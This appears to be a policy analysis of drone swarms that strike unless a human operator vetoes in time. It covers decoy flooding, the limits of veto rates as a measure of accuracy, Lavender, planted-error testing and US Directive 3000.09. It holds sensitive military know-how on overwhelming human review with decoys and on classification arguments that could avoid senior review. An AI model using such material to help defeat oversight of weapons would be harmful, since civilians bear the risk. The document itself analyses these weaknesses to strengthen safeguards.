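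A Russian drone targeting propane tanks at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia killed three civilians on 6 July 2026. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) identifies them as a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties. Although the planners could not have known who would be there, anyone could have expected people at a petrol station in a city. A risk map drawn honestly would have ruled out an autonomous attack there, so the case counts more against those who launched the drone than against the idea of rating areas by risk.

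Advance approval is most defensible where bystanders are least likely to appear, such as among warships far from shipping lanes, and when it lasts minutes instead of hours. Elsewhere, commanders can limit where the swarm searches for targets, and a person can still approve each one. If jamming makes that impossible, the drone can at least be programmed to break off when its camera detects an unexpected person within the blast area. This safeguard works without a communications link, but it depends on the same camera and software that might have mistaken a tractor for a tank.

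## Can an enemy use decoys to exhaust the human veto?

An enemy can use decoys, which are objects or signals that imitate a target, to make a swarm announce wrong targets. Armies have long used decoys to make opponents waste ammunition, and Article 37 of Additional Protocol I lists them among lawful ruses of war. Against a swarm with a veto window, decoys also waste the operator's time, because reviewing a dummy tank takes as long as reviewing a real one. If a review takes ten seconds, an operator who correctly vetoes a dummy has still used a third of a 30-second window.

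### How decoys crowd out reviews

In the earlier stream of one announcement every 20 seconds, about 10 per cent expire unopened. Suppose that those announcements are all real vehicles, some of them tractors, and that the swarm also announces three decoys for each one. The unopened share then rises to 52 per cent. The table gives the queue formula's results for different numbers of decoys, again with ten-second reviews and a 30-second window:

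| Decoys per real vehicle | Average gap between announcements | Never opened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 seconds | 10% |
| 2 for every 3 vehicles | 12 seconds | 20% |
| 1 | 10 seconds | 25% |
| 3 | 5 seconds | 52% |

If the operator recognises 80 per cent of the tractors under review, adding three decoys per vehicle increases the share of announced tractors that the swarm attacks from about three in ten to about six in ten.

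In the burst of 20 announcements, adding 40 decoys reduces the share the operator can review from 15 to 5 per cent. If two of the 20 vehicles are tractors, the average number of tractor strikes that the operator fails to veto rises only from 1.76 to 1.92, because the operator was already vetoing so few. Decoys do more damage where the operator could otherwise keep up with the announcements.

The number of munitions also limits how many attacks a swarm can announce at once. A swarm of 20 one-way drones can announce only 20, so decoys would replace real targets on the list rather than make it longer. The operator would still review three of the 20, but if the software could not tell decoys from vehicles, about 13 of the drones would fly at decoys. Each veto of a decoy would also free a drone to announce an attack on another decoy.

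### Whether unreviewed attacks proceed or wait

The enemy's gain from decoys depends on how the swarm handles announcements that nobody has opened. The next table compares a timed veto with the rule that holds each attack until an operator has reviewed it. The swarm has 60 munitions and one operator, who recognises 80 per cent of both tractors and decoys. Real vehicles stay for 60 seconds on average, and decoys stay where they are.

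| Scheme | Right targets hit | Tractors hit | Munitions spent on decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed veto, no decoys | 10.9 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Timed veto, 40 decoys | 10.9 | 1.2 | 38 |
| Hold unopened, no decoys | 4.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Hold unopened, 40 decoys | 1.5 | 0.03 | 8 |

Under the timed veto, 57 of the 60 engagements get no review, and the swarm uses most of its munitions on dummies. Under the hold rule, the swarm attacks almost no tractors but loses two-thirds of its correct hits, because the operator needs ten minutes to review the list. Many small drones could not circle that long. The decoys in effect disarm the swarm, and they would do the same to a swarm that required human consent to fire.

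Neither default gives the operator more time. If attacks proceed, civilians bear much of the risk, and an enemy who does not care about them, or who hopes to publicise their deaths, may welcome the unchecked strikes. If attacks wait, the enemy's vehicles escape, and a commander who watches them leave will be tempted to switch the hold off. A compromise in which the swarm normally holds attacks but proceeds once the queue gets too long would be worse than a consistent hold, because the enemy could remove the human check at will by filling the queue with decoys.

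### Decoys over Ukraine

Russia's long-range drone attacks show how many decoys a determined enemy can send. Russia mixes Shahed attack drones with cheaper decoys, mainly the Gerbera and the Parodiya. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counts 5,131 launches that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the other 40 per cent were decoys. For February 2026, the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026) reports 5,059 drones, about 63 per cent of them Shahed-type and most of the rest Gerberas. *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2026) counts 6,583 launches in April, including 4,335 strike drones, which means about 34 per cent were decoys. For May, Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) cites the analyst Clément Molin's estimate of 30 to 40 per cent, and says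 the decoys are meant to overload air defence.

More recent official totals do not count decoys separately. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) gives 6,473 Shaheds launched and 4,859 destroyed, and mentions decoys but gives no number for them. For 22 to 28 November, Центр журналистских расследований's *На этой неделе ПВО обезвредила 83% дронов РФ, которые атаковали Украину* (2026) cites the General Staff's combined figure of more than 1,900 Shaheds, Gerberas and Parodiyas, of which Ukraine stopped nearly 1,600. The spring shares may no longer hold, because Russia now uses many jet-powered drones. An Air Force spokesman said on 20 November that jets make up as much as 95 per cent of the drones on some days, while on others up to 90 per cent are classic Shaheds (Ukrinform, *Росія запускає до 200 ударних дронів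 щоночі та понад 100 вдень*, 2026).

Decoys are popular because they are cheap. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* reports that a Gerbera decoy costs $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed attack drone costs $50,000 to $70,000. It also reports that Russia planned to build about 50,000 decoys in 2026, alongside 60,000 attack drones. If 40 per cent of a swarm's announcements were decoys, as in the December attacks, the share of announcements left unopened in the stream example would rise from 10 to 20 per cent.

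Defenders cannot ignore a drone just because it looks like a decoy. *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) reports that, according to Ukraine's military intelligence, a new version of the Gerbera decoy, the Gerbera-2, carries a 25-kilogram warhead and can fly 1,200 kilometres. Russia has also attached mock missiles to some Shaheds, after fitting at least one with a real air-to-air missile in late 2025. An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister told Kyiv Post that the aim was to intimidate aircrews and draw the attention of interceptor units (*Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*). Such a decoy only needs to create enough doubt that someone has to check it.

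The Ukrainian figures are limited evidence about a veto because the crews are defending against drones, not supervising an attacking swarm. Interception rates also do not measure how much of the crews' attention went to decoys.

### What false alarms do to attention

Decoys may also cause a "cry wolf" effect, in which people respond to alarms more slowly or less often after many false ones. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as they expected the alarms to be true. When only a quarter were true, they ignored most of them, including real ones. Something similar may be happening in Ukraine, where Frontliner reports that few civilians still react to alerts about Shaheds, although exhaustion after years of war could also explain that.

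False alarms do not inevitably make people ignore real ones. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied collision warnings at American air traffic control centres, where almost half were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings ignored more warnings, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. They were already watching the traffic, so they often dealt with a conflict before the warning sounded. A swarm operator who sees only what the announcements show would not have that advantage.

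An operator who sees mostly dummies could get into the habit of not checking targets, which under a timed veto lets every strike proceed, or of vetoing everything, which keeps the swarm from firing. Decoys could also make an operator more careful, since the experiments on explanations suggest that people check software more closely when it is often wrong. But this operator would be checking for dummies, and might let a strike on a tractor proceed because the tractor is obviously a real vehicle.

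Computer security has a version of the same attack. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021) describes an attacker who sends many fake attacks so that the people who check alerts are too worn out to spot the real ones. It models how fake and real attacks arrive, and tests a remedy in which software periodically highlights some alerts and keeps the others from distracting the operator. Risk was lowest when the operator deliberately ignored a certain share of alerts. A related paper, *RADAMS* (2021), classifies limited attention as an innate weakness that short-term training cannot remove.

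Planned inattention could help a swarm operator only under the hold rule, because hiding 40 announcements under a timed veto would release 40 attacks.

### Defences against flooding

Filtering out decoys before the swarm announces them helps most, because it saves both reviews and munitions. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research group, says drone operators respond to realistic ground decoys by comparing several sensors, analysing behaviour and checking databases. If such checks removed 80 per cent of the decoys in the stream with three decoys per vehicle, the share of announcements left unopened would fall from 52 to 19 per cent. In the burst, the operator could review 11 per cent of announcements instead of 5 per cent.

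Better filters lead the enemy to build better decoys, though, and the institute describes both sides as escalating. A strict filter also rejects some real targets. It does little to protect farmers, because a tractor is a real vehicle and will pass many of the tests that a dummy fails.

Limiting the rate of announcements protects the quality of each review, but decoys then delay the swarm. With a cap of three open announcements and a 30-second window, the 60 announcements take 600 seconds, compared with 210 for the original 20. The operator can review all of them but spends two-thirds of the time on decoys. That delay would suit an enemy who only wants to keep the swarm busy while a convoy escapes.

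Sorting announcements by risk can keep decoys from taking the operator's time, but only if the score counts how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the software gives a suspected dummy a 60 per cent chance of being a wrong target and a truck near houses a 10 per cent chance. A score based on error alone puts the dummy first, so an enemy could fill the front of the queue with poor imitations. If hitting a civilian truck is 20 times as bad as wasting a munition, the truck scores 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the dummy only 0.6, so the operator sees the truck first. The swarm still wastes munitions on the dummies unless it holds those attacks.

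Reserve operators work well against a steady stream of announcements. Three people sharing one queue would leave only about 2 per cent unopened, even with three decoys per vehicle. A burst of 60 announcements is much harder to handle, since reviewing them all in 30 seconds takes 20 people. The reserves also have to be at their screens already, because someone who needs 15 seconds to reach a console and understand the scene can finish just one review before the windows close. A force could give its reserves other work that they can drop at once, but it would still have to pay and train them for attacks that may rarely come.

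The last defence is automatic withdrawal. The swarm stops attacking, and leaves if necessary, when more announcements are open than its operators can review in time. The trigger should be the number of unreviewed announcements, not the number of suspected decoys, because software that could reliably recognise decoys would not have announced them. With a limit of three announcements for one operator, the ordinary burst of 20 would trigger a withdrawal even without decoys. That would be inconvenient for the commander, but the swarm would indeed have too few operators for the way it was attacking.

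Withdrawal gives an enemy an easy way to drive a swarm off. This is usually acceptable for a swarm hunting vehicles, since an untouched dummy truck does no damage and the real trucks may turn up again. Filters and extra operators can make flooding harder, and the hold rule can keep the swarm from striking whatever gets past them before a human has checked it.

Attacking by default makes more sense for interceptor drones defending a city, because they have no time to hold fire and an apparent decoy may be a Gerbera-2 with a live warhead. If the airspace is clear of friendly and civilian aircraft, most mistakes would waste an interceptor rather than kill someone, although enough mistakes could leave the city without interceptors when the next wave arrives.

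## Does a low veto rate mean the system is accurate?

The veto rate, the share of announced engagements that operators veto, depends on the operators as much as on the swarm. If nobody is watching, the rate is zero however accurate the swarm is. So if operators vetoed only ten of 1,000 announced engagements, a commander cannot conclude that the swarm is right 99 per cent of the time.

### Very different swarms can have the same veto rate

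Let q be the error rate, d the catch rate and f the share of right engagements that operators veto by mistake. The veto rate is then

v = qd + (1 − q)f

The first term covers wrong engagements that operators stop, and the second covers right ones that they stop by mistake. If operators never veto a right engagement (f = 0), a veto rate of 1 per cent fits all of these cases:

| Error rate | Catch rate | Veto rate | Wrong strikes per 1,000 announcements |
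|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 0 |
| 5% | 20% | 1% | 40 |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 90 |

It also fits a swarm that is never wrong, with operators who mistakenly veto one right target in 100.

The scenario with 20 simultaneous announcements has a catch rate of 12 per cent, close to the worst case in the table. If 10 per cent of the announcements are wrong, the veto rate is 1.2 per cent. With 40 announcements at once, the veto rate would fall to 0.6 per cent, although the software would be no more accurate.

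Changes in the veto rate over time are just as hard to interpret. Vetoes may become more common because the software has got worse, operators have better screens or the enemy has put out more decoys. A commander can learn only the minimum error rate from the vetoes alone. If an investigation confirms that all ten vetoes were correct, at least 1 per cent of the announcements were wrong, but the true share could be far higher.

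The Cipher Brief recommends treating approval rates near 100 per cent under heavy load as a warning, and auditing how often people overrule the software. Under a timed veto, the equivalent warning is a veto rate near zero. But an audit that only counted vetoes would not show which row of the table a swarm belonged in.

### Seeing an error and being willing to object

An operator may fail to veto a mistaken engagement because it looks just like a correct one, or because they have doubts but want more evidence before objecting. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, measures these two causes separately.

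Suppose each announcement makes the operator suspicious to some degree. Wrong engagements look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the groups' average suspicion levels, measured in standard deviations (a unit of spread). The criterion is how suspicious the operator must be before pressing the veto.

The next table uses illustrative numbers, with a sensitivity of 2 and an error rate of 5 per cent. It assumes bell-shaped distributions and enough time to review everything.

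| Criterion, in standard deviations above the average right engagement | Wrong engagements vetoed | Right engagements vetoed | Veto rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 19% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Only the operator's willingness to object changes from row to row, while the swarm's accuracy and the operator's ability to tell right targets from wrong ones stay the same.

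If a wrong strike does ten times as much harm as a right strike does good, the best criterion is about 1.3. The operator would then veto 13 per cent of announcements, more than twice the share that are wrong, and seven in ten of those vetoes would stop a right strike. A commander who saw that record might well tell the operator to stop interfering, which would lower the veto rate but cause more civilian deaths.

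### Why people miss what they seldom see

In visual-search experiments, people looking for a particular item, such as a gun in a bag, miss it more often when it is rare. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. A veto operator has a similar task, in which the rare item is a wrong engagement.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches for an item that was present about half the time with searches for one that was present 1 to 30 per cent of the time, mostly 2 to 5 per cent. The paper notes that rarity alone can raise the share of items missed from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent. When the item was rare, people were much less willing to report it, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell whether it was present (sensitivity) did not reliably change.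 Radiologists and airport security officers showed the effect much as novices did.

The true shift may be smaller, since small studies found larger effects than big ones, possibly because journals favoured striking results. But the direction of the shift was very consistent.

The effect was also larger when people learned after each answer whether it was right. When the item is rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. An operator who watches video of one correct strike after another could similarly come to expect that the next will be correct. Operators who seldom learn the outcome might be less affected.

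In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute most misses of rare items to wandering attention. They tested 60 people with items that were present 10 or 50 per cent of the time. An operator whose mind has wandered lets every strike proceed, which can look much like a reluctance to object, but that operator would need shorter shifts rather than encouragement to veto.

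Better software can make the human check worse. Suppose a new classifier cuts the error rate from 10 to 5 per cent, but operators who now see fewer errors miss 40 per cent of them instead of 20. Two per cent of announcements still lead to wrong strikes, yet the veto rate has fallen from 8 to 3 per cent. This example probably exaggerates the increase in misses, because the experiments compared rare items with items present half the time, but some increase is likely.

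### Attempts to reduce the effect

Researchers have tried to reduce the low-prevalence effect by showing people which parts of a picture they have not yet looked at, splitting the picture in two, and making people wait before answering. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these removed the effect and that adding a second searcher gave mixed results. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards for finding rare items do help, but rewarding operators for vetoes could also encourage them to stop correct strikes.

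The low-prevalence effect disappeared when researchers asked people to pick whatever most resembled the item, instead of asking whether it was present. At an airport, this would mean flagging something in every bag. A swarm operator could more easily name the most doubtful engagement in each burst, though this would delay one strike. Someone would then have to decide whether that engagement was wrong. When another team added such a second step, the effect returned.

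Extra practice cases are more promising. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10 per cent of which contained a T. The students found more of the Ts when they were also given 50 extra displays with feedback on their answers. All of the extra displays, or in some cases half, contained a T. The students also searched slightly longer before deciding there was no T (3.0 seconds instead of 2.8).

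False alarms stayed rare in that experiment. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work that tested seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent items with feedback helped, but they increased false alarms.

In another experiment, students searched for either a T or an O. The extra displays mainly helped them find the letter that appeared in those displays more often. So practice with mislabelled tractors might do little to help an operator spot a military ambulance.

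### Lavender and the 20-second check

Reviewers can also reject very little because their check could not have found the errors. Reports about Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza, describe a check of this kind. For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, Abraham (2024) interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the software rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked 37,000 people as potential targets. Unlike a swarm with a timed veto, Lavender required officers to approve strikes on listed people.

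The 20-second figure comes from one senior officer, "B.", who said he spent about that long on each name, only to make sure that the person was male. The 10 per cent error rate comes from a random sample of several hundred names. According to the sources, intelligence staff checked the sample by hand about two weeks into the war and found 90 per cent accuracy in identifying people affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

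Officers who check only whether a person is male cannot catch a man listed by mistake. Suppose 10 per cent of the names were wrong and one in ten of those wrong names was a woman's. Officers would reject 1 per cent of all names, the same share as if the software were 99 per cent accurate and they caught every error.

Lack of time does not fully explain such short checks. B. said he did dozens of checks a day, and 60 checks of 20 seconds take only 20 minutes. The 10 per cent figure may not have stayed accurate. B. said that on days with too few targets, officers lowered the score needed to mark a person as a target, which would probably have caused more mistakes.

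The army rejects this account. *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), published by the Guardian, denies that the army uses AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and says the army's directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The officers, however, were describing what people did, not what the directives required. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the officers' claims.

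A December 2024 Washington Post report, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, supports parts of the officers' account and complicates others. Three of those interviewed said Lavender scored how likely people were to be militants, which conflicts with the army's description. Analysts' checks of targets from Lavender and another system could take from three minutes to five hours, so 20 seconds was not universal. But two people said the army had cut the number of human intelligence sources needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one, and another said that at times the only requirement was that the target was male. The army replied that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

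In August 2025, *Revealed*, a Guardian investigation syndicated in the Irish Examiner, reported that an army intelligence database listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by that May. It calculated that five in six of the Palestinians killed were civilians. That proportion is not Lavender's error rate, because the total includes bystanders and people killed in strikes unrelated to Lavender. Comparing the database with the list of people whom Lavender marked and the army attacked would be more informative.

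In September 2026, the documentary *NAZA* added testimony from 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). O'Donoghue (2026), in *The Real “NAZA”*, written for the advocacy group HonestReporting, accuses the film of misleading editing and unsubstantiated claims. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that when people approve targets in seconds, their approval is very little evidence of who is being killed. This follows from the short review time, even if some of the testimony is wrong. The share of names that analysts rejected does not appear to be public, and it would not settle whether the system was accurate.

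### Fake guns in real luggage

To find out how many errors people catch, someone has to plant errors and count. Airports have done this for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the US aviation regulator's plan to show screeners fake images of guns and other threats and record their responses. The technique, threat image projection, adds an X-ray image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system reveals that the weapon is fake and removes it from the image, and the screener checks the bag again.

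In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more fake images also did better in covert tests, when auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. But the screeners caught only 79 per cent of the real items, a lower share than of the fake images. Even an accurate score on planted errors can therefore overstate how many real errors a person will catch.

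The fakes may be easier to spot than real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images, and about a third looked artificial or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may learn to spot fakes instead of weapons. Swarm operators shown planted tractors with the wrong shadows would likewise learn to look for fakes instead of mistaken targets.

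### What 60 planted errors can prove

Suppose a force plants 60 wrong engagements among a swarm's announcements and the operators veto all of them in time. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of this result is (1 − m)^60, which falls to 5 per cent when m is 4.9 per cent. The force can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below about 5 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 per cent would take about 300 planted errors without a miss. If operators missed three of the 60, the force could only say that the rate is below about 12 per cent.

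This holds only if the planted errors resemble real ones and operators face them under the same load. A test that plants sixty copies of the same tractor is little evidence of how well operators catch ambulances. Announcing the errors one at a time would not measure how operators perform in bursts of 20, when they never open most of the announcements. Errors that expire unopened must also count as misses.

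With a measured catch rate, the veto rate finally becomes useful. Rearranging the formula gives

q = (v − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the veto rate is 1.2 per cent, and operators never veto a correct target but catch only seven of the 60 planted errors, or 12 per cent. The estimated error rate is then about 10 per cent. With so few catches, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95 per cent range runs from about 5 to 25 per cent. With 70 catches out of 600, the range would narrow to about 8 to 13 per cent.

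Collecting that many cases takes time. If errors were planted at the airport's rate of 2.9 fake images per 100 bags, it would take about 2,070 announcements, or more than 100 bursts of 20, to include 60 of them.

### The danger of false cases in live operations

If an airport screener misses a fake gun, nobody gets hurt. Under a timed veto, if the operator misses a planted engagement and no other safeguard stops it, a drone could attack whatever is at the planted location. Planted cases should therefore appear only on the operator's screen, with no drone assigned and no entry on the swarm's shared map.

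Planted cases also take up review time. In the burst of 20, an operator who spends ten seconds on a planted case can review only two real announcements instead of three. If two of the 20 are wrong, the average number caught falls from 0.24 to 0.16. Over 100 such bursts, about eight more wrong strikes would go ahead because the operator was busy with a planted case.

Operators might also relax after passing a test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system reveals that it contains no fake threat. An operator who has just caught a planted error could likewise assume that the real announcements are fine.

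It is safer to plant errors in live operations only when the operator has time to spare, and to test bursts in exercises where the drones carry no explosives. The exercises should include covert tests, such as driving a real tractor across the range without warning the operator.

Operators may still behave differently in an exercise. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which people found more items when they knew a camera was recording them, although the low-prevalence effect remained. A mistaken veto has no consequences in an exercise, whereas in combat it may let a rocket launcher escape. Both differences would make operators look better in tests than in combat. But real danger could sharpen their attention, so nobody can know the size of the gap, or even its direction, without checking real strikes.

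### Reviewing strikes and keeping logs

After an operation, reviewers who took no part in it could examine a random sample of the strikes that nobody vetoed. If 27 of 300 were wrong (9 per cent), and humans had vetoed 1.2 per cent of all proposed strikes, correctly each time, then about 10 per cent of the proposed strikes were wrong and the vetoes caught about 12 per cent of those errors. This method measures real errors under real conditions, but people may already have died from them.

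The reviewers also need evidence that the operator did not have. A one-way drone destroys its own camera, and the last picture it sent may be the one that misled the operator. Reviewers who assume that every man killed was a fighter will find few errors. Satellite images, intercepted messages and witnesses can help but are often hard to obtain during a war.

Logs are cheaper and take no review time from the operator. They should record when each announcement appeared, whether the operator opened it, how long it stayed open and whether a veto arrived in time. Suppose the operator opened 150 of 1,000 announcements and vetoed 12 of those. The veto rate is 1.2 per cent overall but 8 per cent among those opened. If the operator chose which ones to open at random and all 12 vetoes were correct, the other 850 probably included at least 68 wrong engagements.

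From the first day, a force can count the announcements that its operators never opened, which certainly had no review. Operators may also open announcements without reading them, especially if commanders use the logs to assign blame and operators click through every picture to protect themselves.

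## How do US policy and international proposals treat a swarm with a veto window?

No public US rule limits how many of a swarm's strikes may go ahead without anyone opening the announcement. The main US policy on weapons that choose their own targets is Directive 3000.09, an internal order of the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). The directive would require senior officials to approve a swarm that hunts vehicles and attacks unless somebody objects, but they could approve it with a veto window of any length.

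### Which version is in force

The department issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. President Trump ordered another update in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days to issue it and requires a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September.

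As of early December 2026, the January 2023 version is the latest one publicly known. The Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed that version in mid-August. That was three weeks before the deadline, so it doesn't show whether the department met it. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so some of the new policy may never become public.

The memorandum gives some idea of what an update might contain. It tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which officials can cite if they find the approval process too slow. It also tells agencies to adopt only AI that is "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary. Supporters of a working veto can cite that requirement.

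### Three swarms, two legal classes

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to what news reports often claim. US policy also does not require a "human in the loop". That phrase never appeared in the 2012 directive, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

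The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapon systems by who selects the target. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators step in and end engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon malfunctions. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Its software may find possible targets, show them to the operator, decide when to fire and steer the weapon.

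The 2023 version dropped the word "human" before "operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the change but added that the new text defines an operator as a person, so a second computer program could not do the supervising.

| Swarm | Who selects the targets | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Finds targets and attacks unless vetoed | The software | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
| Attacks only a target group that an operator chose beforehand | The operator | Semi-autonomous |
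| Finds targets and waits for consent | The operator | Semi-autonomous |

How a swarm with a chosen target group is classified depends on how narrow the group is. The group must be a discrete set, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than a type of target, such as one model of tank. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, calls this definition the most significant clarification in the new text (Scharre 2023, *Noteworthy*).

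If an operator sees a convoy of 20 trucks and selects it, the swarm is semi-autonomous, with or without a veto window, even if the drones divide the trucks among themselves and choose the order of attack. If the operator instead tells the swarm to attack any military truck along ten kilometres of road, the swarm is autonomous because the software selects the trucks. The swarm is harder to classify if the convoy splits up or a civilian bus joins it, because the directive does not explain how much a group can change before it becomes a different one. The safest course is then for the operator to select the targets again.

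Patriot and Aegis already have both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, and a swarm could too. Scharre notes that under the 2023 text, a weapon with any autonomous mode no longer counts as semi-autonomous. A swarm that normally waits for consent but has an emergency setting for a timed veto would therefore be treated as autonomous.

The definitions may also miss software that is not on the drones. CSIS argues that the "kill chain" software that combines sensor data and decides what to strike should itself count as a weapon system. If a server at headquarters picks 20 targets and sends each drone a set of coordinates, someone could describe the drones as ordinary guided weapons, even though no person selected the targets. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) also wants the definitions updated but sees no need to replace them.

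### Does silence count as selecting a target?

A developer who wanted to avoid senior review could argue that the operator of a timed-veto swarm selects the targets by stopping some attacks and letting others proceed. The wording gives this argument some support, because a semi-autonomous weapon may do a great deal on its own as long as the operator keeps control over "the decision to select" targets, and a veto is a form of control. An operator who studies a picture for ten seconds and sees no reason to object has also made a real decision.

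The argument was stronger under the earlier text. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defined target selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, and one could say that nobody had determined anything until the window closed. The 2023 text changed "determination" to "identification". A swarm identifies its target before it sends the announcement, so the operator can only cancel a selection that the software has already made. A change to one word is limited evidence, though, and Scharre, who set out to comment on the most significant changes, did not mention this one.

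There is a better reason to reject the argument under both versions, which is that each defines autonomous weapons to include those that an operator can override. If failing to override a weapon counted as selecting its target, every operator-supervised weapon would be semi-autonomous, and the department would have had no reason to create a separate class with its own exemptions. An autonomous weapon must also need no further operator "input" after activation, which is true of a swarm that fires when its operator stays silent.

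A swarm that holds each attack until the operator has opened the announcement is harder to classify, because it needs operator input to attack. But opening a picture of a target does not select that target. A designer who wants the swarm to count as semi-autonomous can add an "approve" button.

### What senior review involves

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree to development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also agree to fielding.

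Before development, these officials check that the design allows for human judgment, that the system's way of selecting targets accounts for risks to other people and things, and that realistic tests are planned against an enemy who fights back. Lawyers must also have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, the officials must review the test results and confirm that the displays and training have been shown to work, that someone will watch for changes in the surroundings or the data, and that engineers can quickly reprogram the system if it does something unintended.

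For a swarm with a veto window, these checks could be very demanding. The officials could ask what share of planted errors operators catch when 20 announcements arrive together, and what happens when the enemy puts out decoys. But the directive does not require those particular tests, so officials who had only seen an operator veto one drone could conclude that the veto works.

A weapon needs a new review if it changes so much that the old approval no longer covers it. The directive lists such changes, including those to algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets and expected enemy countermeasures. A swarm approved for open desert would probably need another review before it was used against trucks in farmland. But the list does not include the length of a veto window or the number of drones per operator, so a force could cut the window from 30 seconds to five and claim that it had only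 adjusted a setting. The officials could prevent this by writing a minimum window and a maximum swarm size into their approval.

The deputy secretary of defence may waive the review in urgent cases. The 2012 text required the three approving officials to request a waiver together, and did not let it cover the legal review. Scharre points out that since 2023 any one of them can request it. The new waiver clause also no longer exempts the legal review, although another part of the directive still requires the armed services to carry one out.

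Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the Pentagon's review process is. Nine months after the 2023 update, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon was staying quiet about its reviews of lethal autonomous weapons. Officials could have approved or rejected a swarm with a veto window without the public knowing.

### Why an attacking swarm is not exempt

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review. The table shows whether each exemption covers a swarm that searches a road for military trucks and attacks them unless an operator objects.

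| Exempt from senior review | Does the truck-hunting swarm qualify? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode | No, because the software selects the trucks |
| Operator-supervised weapons that protect staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships from urgent or mass attacks | No, because the swarm is attacking, not intercepting an attack |
| Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels | No, unless the trucks threaten such vehicles |
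| Non-lethal weapons that use no physical force, such as some jammers | No, because the drones carry explosives |

The exemptions for supervised weapons cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, not people. A truck or aircraft counts as equipment even with people inside, so the truck's driver does not rule out an exemption. The swarm does not qualify because it is used to attack rather than defend. A swarm that targeted soldiers on foot would be excluded for that reason and also because its targets are people.

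Interceptor drones that protect a base from incoming drones are exempt, and the 2023 text broadened the exemption to cover "networked" defence, in which the weapon may be far from the people it protects. Scharre explains that under the earlier rule, people near the weapon could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. An operator supervising distant interceptors can shut them down only over the radio link.

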